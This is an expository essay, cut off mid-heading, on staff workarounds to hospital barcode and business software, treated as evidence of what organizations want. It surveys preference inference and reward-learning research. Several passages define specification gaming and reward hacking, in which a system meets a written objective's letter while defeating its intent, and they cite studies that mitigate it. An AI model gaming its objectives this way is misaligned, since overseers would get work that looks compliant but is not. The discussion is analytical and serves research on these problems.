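# Staff workarounds as evidence of what an organization wants

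## What a workaround is and what it might reveal

A workaround is an informal departure from the prescribed use of a system or procedure that lets staff get work done when something blocks them. A common example occurs in hospitals with barcode medication administration, where a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug before giving a dose, and the software raises an alert if they do not match the doctor's order. Sometimes the nurse cannot scan the wristband because it is chewed, soaked, or missing. The dose is still due, so the nurse gives it without the scan and enters a reason.

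Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, they counted 3,631 times that nurses went ahead without scanning the patient because the wristband barcode was unreadable or missing. The problem has lasted, and ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety group, listed barcode workarounds among its top ten concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

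The nurse seems to break a rule in order to do what the rule is for. If so, the workaround is a clue to an aim that the software's rules only partly express. Organizations rarely write down everything they want from a system, so anyone who later redesigns it has to infer the aim from other evidence. Researchers disagree about how useful workarounds are for this. According to *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014), researchers who study compliance treat them as failures of control, while those who study process redesign treat them as an important source of improvement.

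### Basic terms

Kobayashi, Fussell and Xiao observed and interviewed staff at a major teaching hospital for a 2005 study, and defined workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". The definition is weakest in calling workarounds temporary. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, a synthesis of some 300 articles, replies that a workaround may last for years and may respond to the normal workflow itself. In one factory that Alter cites, engineers installed a manual workaround as a stopgap while they integrated a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on the workaround and prevented the engineers from removing it, and the factory never fully exploited the machine. A workaround's long life therefore shows that it suits the people who use it, but not that it suits the organization.

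An override is a workaround that the system permits and records, in which a person rejects or changes its recommendation. When the nurse with the unreadable wristband overrides the system, the log records the reason. A shadow system is a spreadsheet, database or other tool that staff use without formal approval, alongside or instead of the official system. It may leave no trace in the official records, so a researcher usually has to find it by asking staff or watching them work.

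Many workarounds start from a misfit between what a system requires and what the work requires. Alter mentions a company whose software could not issue a purchase order for zero dollars. When a vendor offered something free, staff entered a price of five dollars.

Two other kinds of software recur in this research. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs a company's purchasing, stock, finance and other functions on one shared database, often with fixed sequences of steps. An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or clinic uses to document and order care. It often includes decision-support alerts, which are warnings or recommendations that appear when an order or entry triggers a rule. Most such systems also keep an event log, a time-stamped record of the steps in each case.

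### How a workaround comes about

Alter broadly defines a workaround as a change to an existing way of working, made to get past what staff see as an obstacle to an organizational or personal goal. A workaround requires an established process or policy, a goal, an obstacle, and someone who can imagine a way past the obstacle and carry it out.

The theory then follows a sequence that starts with the intentions of designers and managers and the staff's own goals and values. These, together with years of unplanned adaptation, shape the structure of the work, including its rules, performance targets, monitoring and rewards. When staff run into an obstacle and see a need to get round it, they think of possible workarounds and weigh the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each, including the chance that someone will notice. They then choose one or drop the idea. A workaround has consequences both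 on the spot and elsewhere in the organization, for example when a false entry misleads another department.

This account is useful for inferring aims from behavior because it shows how much else affects what people do. Two nurses with the same view of what the hospital wants may behave differently because only one knows a way around the obstacle, or because only one has a supervisor who checks the logs. Kobayashi and colleagues add that workarounds often depend on who owes whom a favor, which has little to do with the organization's purposes.

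Alter developed the theory from published examples and extended it until it fitted them, so its fit with those examples is not an independent test. Alter's search also found no accounts of workarounds that staff considered but never attempted. This gap matters here because a nurse who thinks of skipping a check, then decides that the check is there for good reason, also reveals something about the system's aim.

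### Error, sabotage and fraud

A workaround is intentional, so a nurse who decides not to scan has worked around the system, but one who forgets has made a mistake. Alter also excludes sabotage and other attacks by outsiders. Fraud by insiders is harder to classify. It fits Alter's definition, which includes workarounds that serve only a personal goal, and Alter declines to draw an exact boundary between questionable workarounds and illegitimate ones.

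Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, think this is too broad. They reviewed 84 papers on information systems and found that researchers mostly use the word more narrowly, for an alternative path that people take to the same goal when the designed path is blocked, without removing the block. On this definition, the hospital employees who looked up a congresswoman's medical records out of curiosity were not working around the privacy safeguards, because no approved path led to that goal. The definition also excludes a worker in another study who deliberately brought in computer viruses from a child's machine. Health researchers tend to draw a similar line. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, left malicious violations and misconduct out of their review, and Koppel and colleagues judged that none of the workarounds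 they identified was malicious. Still, the term is used loosely, and only 17 of the 58 studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed defined it.

The narrower definition counts an act as a workaround only when it pursues the same goal as the designed path. A researcher must then already know the goal to classify the act, so the classification cannot serve as evidence of what the goal was. It is safer to identify workarounds by what staff visibly do, which is to depart from prescribed use to get past a block, and to leave open whose goal the departure serves. This keeps self-serving acts in the sample, and the researcher has to sort them out with other evidence.

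Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk also distinguish deliberate blocks from accidental ones. Extra steps that slow a nurse down to catch errors are deliberate, while the missing zero-dollar purchase order is an accident of design. A workaround for an accidental block is easy to reconcile with the designer's aim, but one for a deliberate block may mean that the designer misjudged the work or that staff have defeated a safeguard.

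### Specified and intended objectives

The specified objective of a system is the goal written into it through its rules, metrics or cost function. The intended objective is the goal the organization wanted the system to serve, which may never have been written down. Software developers are familiar with the difference between the two. The textbook chapter *Enterprise system complexity* describes a British consultancy of the late 1980s that tried to deliver systems "fit for purpose" rather than "fit to specification". Clients' specifications often turned out to be inaccurate, and the faults emerged only in pilot testing, when employees began to work around the new system.

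"The organization" is a convenient phrase for several groups of people, whose aims can conflict. Alter's model keeps the intentions of designers, the intentions of managers and the goals of staff apart, and warns that managers and designers may misunderstand each other. The cases that Alter collects show how differently the groups can see one system:

- **Designers.** The designers of an order-entry system for nursing homes built in a block against excessive doses. Staff entered the same drug several times to reach the dose on the order, instead of raising the matter with the pharmacist or physician.
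- **Executives.** A hotel chain limited email attachments to a few megabytes and blocked social networks. One marketing manager paid personally for a private network to get round the policy, with the tacit support of the hotel's general manager.
- **Front-line staff and customers.** Call-center agents spoke of "lying to the computer" to get past screens that stopped them from meeting customers' expectations.

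Workarounds can also reflect a profession's aims. In *Workarounds*, an editorial in a Pennsylvania patient-safety journal, Deutsch (2017) traces many of them to the professional and ethical duty that clinicians feel toward the patient in front of them. Staff who feel this duty may give up a less important goal for a more important one, as when an emergency department delays some documentation during a surge of patients. The order in which people give up goals is among the more informative things a workaround can show, but here it reflects the clinicians' priorities, which may differ from those of the finance office.

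### The letter and the intention of a rule

An act can follow or break the letter of a rule, and it can serve or defeat the rule's intention. The table below applies both distinctions to the software's rule that each dose requires a matching scan first, taking the intention to be that the right patient gets the right drug.

| | Serves the intention | Defeats the intention |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the letter** | Ordinary compliance: the nurse scans the band on the patient's wrist and the drug, then gives the dose. | Specification gaming: the nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode taped to a cart, and the software records a match without any check at the bedside. |
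| **Breaks the letter** | Helpful workaround: the wristband is unreadable, so the nurse confirms the patient's identity another way and gives the right drug. | Harmful violation: the drug's barcode is damaged, and the nurse gives the drug unchecked. It is the wrong one. |

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a specified objective while defeating its intention. AI researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward used in training. A helpful workaround does the opposite, breaking the letter of a rule while serving its intention. Yet the nurse who scans a copied barcode is also getting past a block informally, so "workaround" covers both kinds of act, and a researcher can't tell them apart by the word alone. The software's record doesn't help, because a copied barcode looks the same in it as a real scan. Koppel and colleagues found copies on carts, doorjambs and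 nurses' belt rings, and explained them as a way to save time and effort, so gaming in this sense doesn't require a bad motive.

Marjolein van Offenbeek draws much the same distinction in the University of Groningen's *Digital workarounds* (2026), which reports on a study of 116 professionals and managers at two hospitals. Workarounds that departed from both the designed use of the health record and the organization's intent led to downward spirals of missing and wrong data. For example, a physician who is unsure of a billing code enters a random one to get on with the consultation and never corrects it, so the hospital fails to recover the proper cost of the treatment.

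That example also shows that one act can belong in different cells of the table. The random code is harmful to the aim of correct reimbursement but may help the physician give the patient full attention, so the column depends on the aim. The row depends on the rule, because the software accepts the random code as a valid entry although the hospital's policy presumably does not. Anyone placing an act in the table therefore has to say which rule and which aim they mean.

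The number of workarounds a study counts depends partly on what local rules forbid, and even what looks like the same rule can vary between hospitals. In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) set out to count workarounds in four Dutch hospitals as deviations from each ward's own protocol. When a patient had no barcode, three of the hospitals told nurses to select the patient by hand, and the fourth had no instruction. Some hospitals' procedures called for attaching the wristbands of short-stay surgical patients to the medication cart, which is close to a practice that Koppel and colleagues classed as unauthorized.

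### The question

The question is when a workaround makes one account of the intended objective more probable than another. A single workaround will seldom establish what an organization wants, but it may fit one account better than its rival. Preference inference uses the same test to estimate what someone wants, given their choices and a model of how they choose.

A hospital may want its barcode system mainly to help patients get the right drug on time, or it may want above all a complete electronic record of every dose. A nurse who cannot scan a wristband, asks the patient's name, gives the drug and records an override is acting as we would expect if the hospital wanted the first. Deutsch describes a nurse who found that the barcode on a high-risk drug was damaged, gave the drug, then went back to the storage area and scanned an undamaged package to complete the documentation. The scanner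 then indicated that it was the wrong medication for that patient. The scan came too late to protect the patient, and it makes most sense if the nurse believed the hospital would look for a complete record.

Both nurses faced a barcode that would not scan, but their workarounds suggest opposite things about what the hospital wants. Each workaround is evidence first of what the nurse was trying to do. It is evidence of the hospital's aim only if we assume that the nurse knew what the hospital wanted and was acting on it. The nurse who scanned the second package may have known only what the hospital checks.

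## How an objective can be inferred from behavior

The nurse who scanned a second package after giving the drug may have wanted a complete record, or may only have wanted to avoid a supervisor's questions. Preference inference is a way to weigh such explanations. A researcher lists the objectives the person might have been pursuing, works out how likely each one would have made the observed act, and adjusts their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

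P(objective | action) = P(action | objective) × P(objective) / P(action)

The vertical bar means "given". P(objective) is the prior, the probability the researcher gives an objective before seeing the action. P(action | objective) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that objective would take that action. P(action) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to one.

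An act that is equally likely under two objectives is not evidence for one over the other, however unusual the act is. Researchers can find support only for objectives they consider, so those who consider only respectable aims will conclude that the staff had respectable aims.

### The choice model

The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. If the model assumed perfect choice, a single slip would rule out the person's real objective for good. Researchers therefore often use a model in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes err, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

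P(action | objective) = exp(β × utility of the action) / sum of exp(β × utility) over the choice set

An action's utility measures how well it serves the objective, and the choice set contains the options the person had. The exponential function, exp, turns each utility into a positive weight, and an action's probability is its share of the total weight. AI researchers call someone who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

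The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, so behavior carries no information about the objective. As β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. The derivation assumes that a person's choices fall short of the best available utility by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption, and the formula describes the one that assumes nothing further about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

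This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about someone's mistakes, but it does not show that nurses or purchasing clerks make mistakes this way. A nurse who does not know that the ward has a wristband printer will never use it, and no value of β describes that well.

Only differences in utility affect the result, so adding the same amount to every option changes nothing. Doubling all the utilities and halving β also changes nothing, so a weak preference followed reliably can look the same as a strong preference followed carelessly. The problem persists in current work on language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method for estimating people's rewards and reliability together that needs extra assumptions because the two can otherwise be indistinguishable.

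With only two options, the formula simplifies to an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of first − utility of second)))

With β = 1, a person choosing between two options picks the better one 73 percent of the time if it is better by one unit, and 88 percent of the time if it is better by two. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. AI developers use it to fit a reward to people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. It also suits the simplest kind of override, in which a person either accepts or rejects a recommendation.

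### A nurse with an unreadable wristband

Suppose a nurse finds that a patient's wristband will not scan. The nurse can reprint the wristband (A), identify the patient by name and chart (B), or skip the dose (C). A researcher considers three objectives the nurse might have:

- **H1:** only the recorded scan counts.
- **H2:** the right patient should get the drug on time.
- **H3:** the nurse wants to save effort.

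The utilities below are invented for illustration. Under H2, for example, reprinting has some value because the right patient still gets the drug, but less than B because the dose is late. Under H3, skipping the dose is worth less than B because the nurse will have to explain it later. The numbers in parentheses are the choice model's probabilities at β = 1.

| Objective | A: reprint | B: name and chart | C: skip | Probability of the objective after B |
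|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: recorded scan | 2 (0.79) | 0 (0.11) | 0 (0.11) | 0.07 |
| H2: right patient, on time | 1 (0.24) | 2 (0.67) | 0 (0.09) | 0.46 |
| H3: less effort | 0 (0.09) | 2 (0.67) | 1 (0.24) | 0.46 |

Under H1, the three options have weights of exp(2), exp(0) and exp(0), or 7.39, 1 and 1. The total is 9.39, so the probability of B is 1/9.39, or 0.11. Under H2, the weights are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so the probability of B is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. H3 only swaps the weights of the other two options, so the probability of B is still 0.67.

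The nurse chooses B. If the three objectives were equally probable beforehand, the new probability of each is its likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods. With unrounded likelihoods, the results are 0.07 for H1 and 0.46 each for H2 and H3.

The workaround is therefore fairly strong evidence against H1, since B is about six times as likely under either of the other hypotheses. But it does not distinguish the conscientious nurse from the one saving effort. Changing β would not help, because under both objectives B is worth 2 and the remaining options are worth 1 and 0. Seeing the nurse choose B again would reduce the probability of H1 to about 0.01 but leave the other two equally probable. Only a situation in which they favor different actions could distinguish them.

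The strength of the evidence against H1 also depends on which options the nurse has. If the ward's printer is broken, the nurse can only choose between B and C, neither of which helps get a scan recorded. The probability of B under H1 then rises from 0.11 to 0.5, so B is less than twice as likely under H2 as under H1. The software's log would show the same override whether or not the printer worked, so a researcher would have to know about the printer to interpret it.

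### The written rule as evidence

Someone also chose to write the rule that the nurse worked around. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written objective as evidence of what its author wanted, much as the nurse's act is evidence of what the nurse wanted. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to behave in ways that earn a high numerical reward. A designer writes the reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behavior in them, but it may lead to bad behavior in situations the designer never considered.

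The method rests on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well, judged by their true objective, in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(β × expected true utility of the behavior it produces in the foreseen situations)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective. If two objectives lead to the same behavior in every situation the designer foresaw, the written reward is equally strong evidence for both, even if one of them matches it word for word.

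An exact calculation is usually impractical because the researcher has to compare the written reward with every other reward the designer might have written, and work out how the machine would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. The first sampled some of the alternatives. The second treated the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated the behavior it produces, with β setting the number of pretend demonstrations.

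The method was tested on small grid maps where a robot had to reach a target. A simulated designer wrote a reward for maps that were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Lava, which the designer had not considered, covered 5 percent of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings. Robots that maximized the written reward drove into lava more often than robots that inferred a range of possible objectives and planned for the worst of them. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

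In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the design maps but disagreed about lava. The robot that inferred a range of objectives went to a target on which both sensors agreed. A barcode system has a similar weakness, because once someone tapes a copy of the barcode to a cart, staff can record a scan without checking at the bedside.

Workarounds are worth studying because they often occur in situations that a rule's designer did not foresee, where the wording of the rule is a poor guide to its purpose. When a patient's wristband is readable, a rule that requires a scan before each dose leads to the same behavior whether the hospital mainly wants the right patient treated or mainly wants a complete record, so we can't infer from the rule which it wants. When the wristband is unreadable, the two aims conflict, and the nurse departs from the rule.

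But that is only a presumption. If the software offers "wristband unreadable" in its list of override reasons, someone evidently foresaw the problem and decided the dose could go ahead. Or the designer may have foreseen exactly what the nurse wants to do and blocked it deliberately. Even where the designer's rule is uninformative, the workaround reflects the nurse's aims first.

No people took part in the experiments, and the model assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked.

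Asking a designer to compare objectives can sometimes reveal a preference she forgot to include. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who sets up a program to buy flights and would pay three dollars more to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the program until it picks the right flight from a sample, but it never wrongly picks an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalize them. Her finished reward contains no sign of the omission. The method therefore has her choose between two imperfect rewards, one that would buy a six-dollar overnight flight and another that would buy an eight-dollar daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she dislikes overnight flights. In simulations, as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design did. Managers could similarly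 be asked to choose between two imperfect rules for unreadable wristbands.

A more recent paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), uses people's comparisons to repair the written objective. It drops the assumption that the written reward already leads to nearly optimal behavior, and represents the true reward as the written one plus a correction. People compare the behavior that the written reward produces with the behavior of a reference policy, such as an existing way of doing the job, and the method learns the correction from their preferences using the Bradley-Terry model. Where the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method mostly lowers the score of the worse behavior, because many bad rewards overrate something.

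The tests included a pandemic simulation in which the written reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules even when infections were low. In a diabetes simulation, the written reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. With the number of comparisons allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative in every test. The reference policy didn't have to be good, as long as it provided a useful contrast.

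This method is attractive for studying workarounds because most of the rules in a working system are presumably fine and only a few cases need correcting. It is also natural to compare what the software required with what staff did instead. But a computer generated the preferences in these tests, using the choice model and the true reward. The results therefore show that the method works when people choose as the model assumes.

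*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, which is more cautious than trying to find the right correction.

### Corrections and interruptions

Jeon and colleagues extended the choice model to many kinds of behavior, including some that people don't intend as messages. A person who pushes a robot's arm away from a vase wants to save the vase, but the push also carries information about what the robot should do next time. Jeon and colleagues call such behavior a reward-rational implicit choice. To interpret it, a researcher has to specify the options the person was choosing from and what would have happened under each. The formula then gives a likelihood, as before. The table shows four of their cases with the closest counterparts in workplace software.

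| What the person does | Choice set | What each option leads to | Workplace counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a reward | The rewards the designer could have written | The behavior each would produce in the foreseen situations | Writing a rule into the software |
| Pushes a robot's arm | The pushes the person could have made | The planned path, bent by that push | Changing a recommended quantity |
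| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned | Rejecting a recommendation |
| Leaves the surroundings in some state | The states the person could have left behind | The histories that could have ended in that state | Keeping a spreadsheet for years |

The person's options are usually implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a researcher who gets them wrong may infer the wrong reward. The set of options can also be too large to work with. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that a demonstration is in principle a choice from a huge or even infinite number of possible ones, and proposes learning from rankings instead.

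The kind of intervention a person chooses is also a clue to their objective. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it or told it what to do, and presumably had a reason not to. Similarly, a nurse who overrides an alert could have phoned the pharmacist. Choosing to override may show how urgent the dose was, or only that the pharmacist is slow to answer.

The model also allows evidence to be combined by multiplying the likelihoods of observations that are independent given the objective. *MAVRL* (2026) uses this approach to learn one reward from several kinds of feedback, each with its own likelihood, and reports that combining them recovers the reward better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the model of Jeon and colleagues to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. When β is very large, all three kinds of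 feedback reduce to statements that the chosen behavior is at least as good as the alternative.

Treating each workaround on a hospital ward as independent evidence is a strong assumption. If thirty nurses learned the same workaround from one colleague, their use of it is closer to one observation than to thirty.

Researchers have also become more careful about how much they infer from a correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. It assumes that each correction is better than what the robot was about to do, but not necessarily the best possible action, and that the person saw the robot's behavior as getting steadily worse just before they intervened. How people corrected the robot was especially useful for inferring their goal, while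 the moments before they stepped in were more useful for predicting when they would intervene. The findings largely held for people whose corrections were not used in training. An event log could offer similar information about timing, such as how many times a nurse tried to scan a wristband before giving up.

*Q-OIL* (2026) reports that, across about 40,000 recorded steps in which people had taken over from a learning system, their actions were less effective than those in deliberate demonstrations. The fully trained system would have chosen actions at least as good in the same situations. This suggests that a workaround is evidence only that the staff member thought it was better than what the software required at that moment. It may be a poor model for the next version.

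A single correction can also have too many explanations. If someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table and takes a longer path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) tests keeping the robot's motion fixed and moving the objects around it instead. In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to a cup that didn't matter. None of the models learned from corrections to the robot's motion that the laptop was the problem. From examples in which the laptop was moved instead, one model learned a preference close to the right one. The researchers produced the examples themselves, so the test doesn't show how ordinary users would do this.

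Staff who can't change their software can only change what they enter into it. The employees who entered a price of five dollars for a free item left the rest of the purchase order unchanged, so it is easy to see that the ban on zero prices was the obstacle. It is harder to infer what the company wanted from its purchasing system.

### Long-maintained spreadsheets

Some workarounds leave behind an object rather than a record of individual choices. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a place where people have been living or working already reflects what they want. In their main example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and its instructions don't mention the vase. The vase is still intact even though someone has been walking around the room for some time, which would be unlikely if that person didn't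 care about it.

To calculate the likelihood, they add up all the histories that could have led to the present state:

P(state | objective) = sum of P(history | objective) over all histories that end in that state

A version of the noisy choice model, applied to every step, gives the probability of each history. The state is informative only if different objectives would have led to different states. An intact vase meets that condition, but a carpet does not, because it looks the same whether or not the person likes walking on it.

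The method did well in four of five small simulated worlds. In one, the robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred that it should pick more, although its instructions gave no reward for anything. In another, someone had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot learned to do the same. Two comparison methods that penalized changes to the surroundings failed the harder version of this task because they treated using a battery as damage. The method failed in the fifth world, a room where a vase was far from the person's usual route. The robot walked into the vase because the person would never have broken it anyway, so finding it intact didn't show whether the person cared about it.

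This approach suits a long-maintained shadow system. Suppose a purchasing clerk has kept a spreadsheet of late deliveries alongside the company's ERP system for six years. Delivery dates go out of date unless someone keeps entering them, so a column that is still current is good evidence that the dates matter to somebody. A column that the clerk set up once and never deleted is little evidence of this, because it would still be there whether or not anyone cared about it. A researcher therefore needs to know what would have happened to the spreadsheet if nobody had maintained it. Shah and colleagues gave their method this kind of knowledge about its simulated worlds, which they acknowledge was unrealistic.

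How long the person has been acting also matters. When the method assumed too short a time, its estimate of what the person wanted became uncertain. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at learning what to do. Someone who has picked two apples in a hundred steps evidently doesn't care much about apples. By the same reasoning, six years of weekly entries are much stronger evidence than six entries made in one afternoon, although the two files might look alike if they don't show edit dates.

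Shah and colleagues also found that the inferred objective usually favors keeping things as they are. This could be misleading for a spreadsheet, since people also keep old tools out of habit, like the factory operators who would not give up their stopgap for the grinding machine. The clerk's effort on the spreadsheet shows that the clerk, or someone the clerk answers to, wanted the dates, but the company may not know the file exists.

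The original method could handle only small worlds whose workings were fully known. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended it to simulated moving bodies by reasoning backwards from the observed state through the actions that could have produced it. In some cases, the extended method could imitate a skill from a single state.

### Learning from cases with a known objective

All these methods start with an assumption about how people choose. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption with data. It trains a neural network to predict the objective from behavior, using many examples for which the objective is already known. The behavior can be inefficient, or not even an attempt at the task, as long as it differs consistently from one objective to another.

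In one experiment, a simulated robot arm reached toward the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. The network inferred the task from these gestures well enough for a new robot to score 0.82 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

However, the method needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labeled with the correct reward. On the same pick-and-place task, but with more misleading demonstrations, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. The new behavior also has to come from the same kind of people, acting in the same way, as the training examples. A hospital that wanted to use this method to interpret workarounds would first need many examples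 whose purpose it had established by other means, such as watching the staff and asking them.

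## Why behavior alone does not settle the objective

A hospital that asked its nurses why they had given drugs without scanning the wristband would hear several kinds of reason. Four explanations compete for any workaround:

| Explanation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Omitted aim** | The worker serves an aim that the system leaves out. | A late dose would harm the patient, and the rule takes no account of lateness. |
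| **Missing fact** | The worker knows a fact that the system lacks. | The nurse has looked after this patient all week and knows who it is. |
| **Inability** | The worker cannot do what the system asks. | The band is soaked and the ward's printer is broken. |
| **Private interest** | The worker serves an interest of their own. | The nurse wants to finish the round early. |

A workaround is direct evidence that the specified objective falls short of the intended one only when staff are pursuing an aim that the specified objective omits. A nurse who skips a scan after recognizing the patient may agree completely with the purpose of the rule. So may a nurse with a broken printer, who would have to skip the scan even if recorded scans were all that nurse cared about. Researchers who studied packers at the online retailer Alibaba similarly distinguished deviations due to information from deviations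 due to complexity. Staff may also deviate because they lack skill, which matters when software learns from clinicians' overrides.

More than one explanation can be true at once, and what the worker takes to be a fact can be false. In the earlier calculation, H2 was an omitted aim and H3 was a private interest. The other two explanations did not apply because the researcher knew the nurse's options and the nurse knew nothing that the researcher didn't.

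### Many goals fit the same behavior

More observation will not necessarily show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a goal and a decision procedure that turns the goal into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior. Any behavior is compatible with any goal, because one can always choose a decision procedure that produces that behavior from that goal.

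Suppose a nurse scans every readable wristband and identifies the patient by name when the band is unreadable. All of these pairs predict exactly that:

- The nurse wants safe and timely care, and chooses sensibly.
- The nurse wants nothing, and follows a fixed habit.
- The nurse wants to perform exactly these acts, and always does what he wants.
- The nurse wants unsafe and late care, and reliably picks the worst way to get it.

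When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a goal and a procedure, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair generates the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior. The pair with the fixed habit adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior, so it is close to the simplest possible. The perverse nurse is about as simple as the sensible one, because the only change is to reverse the sign of the goal and have the procedure reverse it back.

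Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the fixed habit, since it has to specify how the person errs in each kind of situation. Their whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single symbol.

The observer in their proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. The hospital can forecast how often nurses will skip scans without knowing which theory is right, but it needs to know if it wants to redesign the software to serve the nurses' goals, since the first and last nurses on the list want opposite things.

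We rule out the perverse nurse because of what we already believe about nurses. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and suggest that people can often agree about each other's motives because they share them. It is harder for an organization to choose between two explanations when both are believable, such as that a nurse is conscientious but has poor judgment, or that she is lazy but has good judgment.

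### Assumptions that restore an answer

The most common solution is to assume a decision procedure, as the choice model does. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, that economists and AI researchers arrived at the same formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' interpretation, people always choose the best option, but their choices look random because they respond to things the researcher cannot see. A nurse who departs from the predicted choice one time in four could therefore be making mistakes or responding to something the researcher missed. The formula fits both cases equally well, so a good fit does not rule out that the researcher missed something.

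Rawat and Rust also describe a trade-off between preferences and beliefs. A researcher who knows what people want can infer what they believe, and one who assumes that their beliefs are accurate can infer what they want, but inferring both from the same choices is much harder. For example, a doctor who overrides a warning about a side effect may think the side effect is unlikely or may think it is minor. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that choices under uncertainty contain little information for separating beliefs from preferences. Expected utility multiplies probability by value, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

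Habits cause a similar problem. Suppose a purchasing clerk accepts the software's recommended quantity 73 percent of the time. The clerk may prefer it by one unit of utility, or may have no preference and tend to click "accept" out of habit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any set of preferences can fit a table of such percentages if the researcher can assume any default tendencies for the person. A larger model or more data of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity.

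Researchers can still make progress by fixing some of the unknowns and estimating the others. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, propose this as a middle way between assuming nothing and assuming perfect rationality. For example, one could take a clinician's goal as given and estimate how biased the clinician's beliefs are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) can estimate preferences together with flaws such as lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier choices because it assumes a particular mathematical form for each flaw.

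Other methods need different data. Schwarzer and colleagues use examples of behavior for which the goal is already known. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) starts with choices between outcomes that are certain, which reveal tastes independently of beliefs, and then uses choices between uncertain outcomes to infer what information people had. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) relies on separate variables that shift people's payoffs and the effort that attention takes. With these variables, a researcher can in principle recover both, and sometimes mistaken beliefs too. A broken printer on a hospital ward is such a variable, because it makes compliance harder without changing how much the nurse cares about the patient.

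It may also be possible to ask people what matters to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people whose demonstrations reflect some of their concerns carefully and others carelessly, so a robot can't tell whether a neglected concern matters to them. It proposes that the robot ask for explanations about those concerns.

### When the model of the person is wrong

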